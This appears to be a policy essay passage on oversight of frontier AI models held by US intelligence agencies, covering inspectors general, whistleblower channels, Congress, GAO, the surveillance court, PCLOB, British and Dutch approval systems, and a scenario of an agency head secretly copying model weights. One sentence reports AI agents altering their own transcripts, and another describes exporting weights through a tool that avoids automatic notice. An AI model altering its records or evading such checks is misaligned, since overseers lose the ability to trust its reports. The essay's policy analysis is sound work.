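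A president who dislikes an inquiry can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, whose office had audited the reforms the NSA made after Snowden's leaks. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required advance notice and reasons, but the judge did not reinstate anyone.

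Inspectors general can still investigate very senior officials. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2026) covers former Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer, whom the office investigated after an anonymous complaint. NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* (2026) reports that the office, led by a former Republican congressman, interviewed 53 current and former employees and found that she had violated department policies. Her lawyer pointed out that the office did not find she had broken any law. The investigation took eight months, and she resigned the day before her interview. Eight months may be fast enough for a workplace conduct case, but a copied model could be moved anywhere in that time.

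Most such investigations depend on an employee speaking up. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. Employees can contact the committees directly, but they must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow the head's instructions on how to do so securely. If the complaint is about the agency head, this warns them early.

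The procedure failed for several weeks in 2019. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to Congress within seven days. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, partly because it was not about an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Congress received the complaint in late September, after the inspector general told the committees that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

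An order to copy an agency's model would fit the definition more easily, because it concerns the agency's own operations. But the employee would have to recognise the order as improper and be willing to risk their career over it. Federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence whistleblowers but mostly leaves enforcement to officials in the executive branch.

### Congress and its auditors

Agency heads must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. In practice, the agency first decides what is significant enough to report. An extra copy of a model may look like routine IT work, so the committees might never ask about it.

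Congress has more power when the executive needs its votes. In June 2026 it failed to extend Section 702, partly because of objections to Bill Pulte, the acting Director of National Intelligence. In his previous job, Pulte had sent the Justice Department mortgage fraud allegations against four of the president's political opponents. Shortly after the votes failed, Trump announced Jay Clayton as his nominee for the post, according to Common Dreams' *As Spying Renewal Stalls in Congress, Trump Pulls Plug on Pulte*. The senior Democrats on both committees praised Clayton, but the head of one privacy group called him as partisan as Pulte.

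This was a crude way to influence an appointment, because the surveillance law expired the next day. Congress could apply the same pressure to get better controls on models, but in most years it has no deadline that gives it this much leverage.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can give Congress the technical help it lacks. Its auditors could compare an agency's list of approved model copies with the copies actually on its machines. But GAO can't sue for records that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so it depends on agencies' cooperation for much of this work.

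Congress also gets advice from the Congressional Research Service, which suggested in July that members consider whether to require testing of some models before release. It also warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. This is some of the most relevant advice Congress has received on the subject, but it concerns the relationship between government and companies and does not cover who inside an agency may copy a model.

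### A court without inspectors and a board without a quorum

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance applications and the yearly rules for Section 702. It can refuse an application or demand changes, but it has no inspectors of its own. For example, it could hardly supervise the FBI's uncounted searches because it didn't know about the tool used to make them.

Patel (2025) suggests in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could use its yearly review to set rules for AI systems that read Section 702 data. She doubts that the court would demand details such as training data and error rates on its own, and wants Congress to make agencies provide them. The court's rules could protect some of the data that a model reads, but they wouldn't determine who can copy the model.

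The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is meant to examine this kind of programme from inside the executive branch, independently and with access to classified information. On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board (Correct)* (2025) reported. One of them was Ed Felten, a computer scientist. Travis LeBlanc, another of the three, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business. It now has one, Beth Williams.

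The board's staff still publish reports under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the board's 2026 report on Section 702 as a call by a former Trump appointee for more warrantless spying, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may still be accurate, but much of the value of having five members was that readers could see whether members from different parties agreed, and this report can't show that.

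The board has published little on AI since then. Patel mentions a report on facial recognition at airports, and PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers only the board's own use. According to the statement, the board used no AI systems of the kind that federal policy covers and did not expect to. An overseer without such tools would struggle to read even a small agency's usage logs. The board's statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2000ee Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, also centres its mandate on action against terrorism, so a model used to hack a foreign government's computers might fall outside it.

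Two of the dismissed members sued. In November 2026, their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office to make it independent (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026) supports the two members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* and notes that the case could affect other agencies.

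The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in the Slaughter case expanded the president's power to remove executive branch officials, with few exceptions. A White House official cited it days later to justify dismissing election commissioners, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. If Congress places a new overseer of AI inside the executive branch, the president may therefore be able to dismiss that overseer as easily as the people it oversees.

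### Prior approval in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance. A minister signs the warrant, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days, and the warrant ends if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

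The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads these judges, also has inspectors who visit the agencies and examine their records. A panel of technical advisers supports the office and could presumably help inspectors examine how an agency uses a model. The commissioner's powers cover surveillance and the use of large collections of personal data. The commissioner could therefore ask which data a model reads, but has no clear power to approve or refuse a second copy of its weights.

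Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee looks at the agencies' policy, spending and administration, so model security falls more naturally within its remit. Its members come from both houses and several parties, but the prime minister nominates them and can keep material out of their published reports. Ministers can also withhold some information from the committee, and it can't stop an operation.

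The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB reviews the minister's permission before the services use powers such as hacking, and its decision is binding. The CTIVD checks afterwards whether the services acted lawfully. Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some of the checking of operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes from before the operation to during it. The CTIVD can order the services to stop these operations, and the minister can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

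The Dutch change makes sense for fast-moving operations, in which a target may switch servers every few hours. It is less suitable for copying, because stopping an operation halfway limits the harm, while a completed copy of a model's weights may already have been copied again. Neither country's surveillance law was designed to control who holds a model. The EU's AI Act doesn't help the Dutch bodies either, because it excludes national security.

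### The double black box

Even an overseer with full legal powers may not understand what an agency's model is doing. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) centers on this problem in national security AI. The outer box is the agency's secrecy, and the inner one is the opacity of the AI system, whose developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

According to Patel's review of the book, Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects agency lawyers to struggle to find out what data was used to train a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether analysts used AI to write an important report, so they may not know which failures to investigate. They may also have little desire to investigate, because both US parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

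Her main remedy is a law that would limit high-risk national security AI and require agencies to report its use to Congress. One model is the system for covert action, in which the president must approve each operation in writing and the executive must inform Congress. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, an expert board modelled on PCLOB, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and much more openness about how agencies intend to use AI.

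Patel supports more reporting but sees a serious weakness in these models. A covert operation is a single event that a president can approve and report, while an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wants to hear about, and its staff would need the expertise to understand them. Patel also doubts that agencies will volunteer much information. She points out that Congress has made the executive review important surveillance court opinions for release, and suggests doing the same for opinions on AI.

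Her proposal to publish summaries of agencies' yearly lists of high-impact AI systems lost its legal basis when Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum.

Patel's objection is much weaker for copying than for misuse. An agency rarely makes a new copy of the weights, and it does so at a particular time and place, so Congress could require a notice for each one. Overseers can also count the copies without understanding how the model reaches its answers, so the main obstacle is the agency's secrecy. To recognise misuse, they also have to deal with the system's opacity.

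### Forethought's proposals under pressure

Four of the ideas Forethought published in 2026 concern oversight. Forethought proposed comprehensive logs of government AI use that legally count as federal records, and automatic reports of suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body such as a court or congressional committee. It also proposed making it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress, and giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit AI in intelligence agencies.

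The table tests each idea against three difficult conditions.

| Proposal | A hostile agency head | A passive Congress | A real emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs kept as federal records | The head can still stop the recording unless someone outside would notice | A later Congress can read them | Causes no delay |
| Automatic reports to a court or committee | Works only if the head can't change what triggers a report | A committee may ignore them; a court needs legal power to act | Causes no delay if reporting doesn't require approval |
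| Easier access to Congress for whistleblowers | Helps if someone knows about the order and dares to speak | The complaint may go nowhere | Causes no delay, but staff may not know whether the emergency is real |
| More audit capacity at GAO | The head can refuse records unless Congress also strengthens GAO's access | GAO can start some work itself, but can't enforce its advice | Auditors arrive afterwards |

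Legal status alone gives records limited protection. In 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of detainee interrogations, although lawyers and members of Congress had advised against it. A federal prosecutor investigated for almost three years and brought no charges over the destruction. Federal record status would protect AI logs better if a separate body also held a copy.

Automatic reports would help most against a hostile agency head, since they don't depend on anyone having the courage to speak up. Reports on ordinary questions to the AI system would produce too many false alarms for a congressional committee to investigate, but reports on copying would be much easier to handle. If an agency moved or copied the system's weights 50 times a year, the committee would receive about one notice a week, and one cleared staff member could follow up on each.

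Forethought also argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write down their reasoning and leave records that other systems can check. Those records may not always be reliable, since agents in the Hugging Face incident could alter their own transcripts. An official could also keep a machine off the reporting system entirely, leaving no log to check.

Congress could adopt these ideas without a separate AI law by adding provisions to the defence and intelligence bills it passes almost every year. Before the November 2026 elections, Forethought noted that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would have more reason to investigate. Such a Congress would be less likely to be passive, but its oversight would also look more partisan.

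### The case against more oversight

Every overseer who can read an agency's logs is another insider. A committee aide could leak the names of people the agency is watching, or a foreign service could recruit the aide. In 2018 James Wolfe, a former head of security for the Senate Intelligence Committee, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information, but said he had given reporters non-public information about the committee's work.

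Agency staff and contractors committed all the publicly known thefts of intelligence secrets described earlier. This doesn't prove that overseers are more trustworthy, because far fewer people work in oversight. A better answer to the risk of theft by overseers is to limit what they can take. They can count copies of a model without seeing any intelligence or holding the weights.

Delay is a stronger objection to prior approval than to reporting, because an agency that detects an attack at night can't wait for a committee to meet. The British urgent procedure partly addresses this problem for surveillance. For models, an agency can get approval for a spare copy at a backup site before an emergency. Staff who fear a later audit may also avoid legitimate work, as some FBI officials believe has happened with Section 702.

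Oversight can also be misused for political ends. A president's opponents could publish selected details from the logs, or the president's supporters could use an inquiry to punish an agency that reached an unwelcome conclusion. Sending notices to senior members of both parties at the same time makes selective use harder. Judges or career auditors may be better than politicians at establishing the facts, though their decisions can still become political.

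Democratic accountability is also an argument for leaving control with the executive. Voters elect the president, who can dismiss a bad agency head, but they don't elect inspectors general or surveillance court judges. This is a fair reason to deny overseers a veto over operations, but a poor reason not to tell Congress that a copy exists, because voters elect Congress too and the president keeps the power to decide.

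### A second copy outside the approved site

Suppose the head of an intelligence agency orders staff to install a second copy of the agency's frontier model in a contractor's building for a small team to use. The agency holds the weights itself and requires two custodians to approve every export. The head says the project is urgent and too sensitive for the usual records.

Two custodians have to agree to copy the model, and a security official has to approve the new site. All three work for the head of the agency, who can replace anyone who refuses. The company that developed the model would have a say only if its contract limits the number of copies, and even then it might not find out about the new one. The surveillance court would have a role if the copy contained Section 702 data, because the court's rules restrict how the agency handles such data. No public rule requires the agency to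 ask anyone else.

The committees would probably learn of the copy only if the head chose to report it or an employee complained. The table compares the present procedure with Forethought's proposals, supposing that Congress extended them to cover copying weights as well as using AI. In the table's scenario, one custodian carries out the order and complains to the inspector general the next day.

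| Time | Present arrangements | With the proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | The copy is finished in about two hours, over a fast connection | The copying takes just as long, but a committee or court receives an automatic notice |
| Day 1 | The inspector general receives the complaint | The custodian can also tell Congress directly |
| By day 15 | The inspector general decides whether it is credible and informs the head | Congress may already have questioned the head |
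| By day 22 | The head must send the complaint to the committees | The committees already have it |
| Months later | An audit may find the copy, if records exist | GAO can compare the sites with a log stored elsewhere |

The present procedure can therefore take three weeks even if everyone obeys the law, and in 2019 it took longer. If both custodians stay silent and the new machines aren't on any official list, the committees may never find out.

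The proposals would cut this delay from weeks to hours, but nobody outside the agency would have to agree to the copy. The head could avoid triggering the automatic notice by having an engineer export the weights through a tool that doesn't send one. Remote attestation would make that harder, as long as the head can't approve the new machine alone.

To prevent copying, a court or another outside body would have to hold part of the decryption key, or approve each new site before the hardware there could decrypt the weights. This would be a much smaller power than a veto over operations, since the agency could keep using its model at every site already approved. Britain's urgent procedure for surveillance warrants, in which a judge reviews a warrant after it takes effect, would be a bad model for this. A judge who refuses permission three days later can end a warrant, but can't establish that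 a contractor has deleted every copy of the weights.
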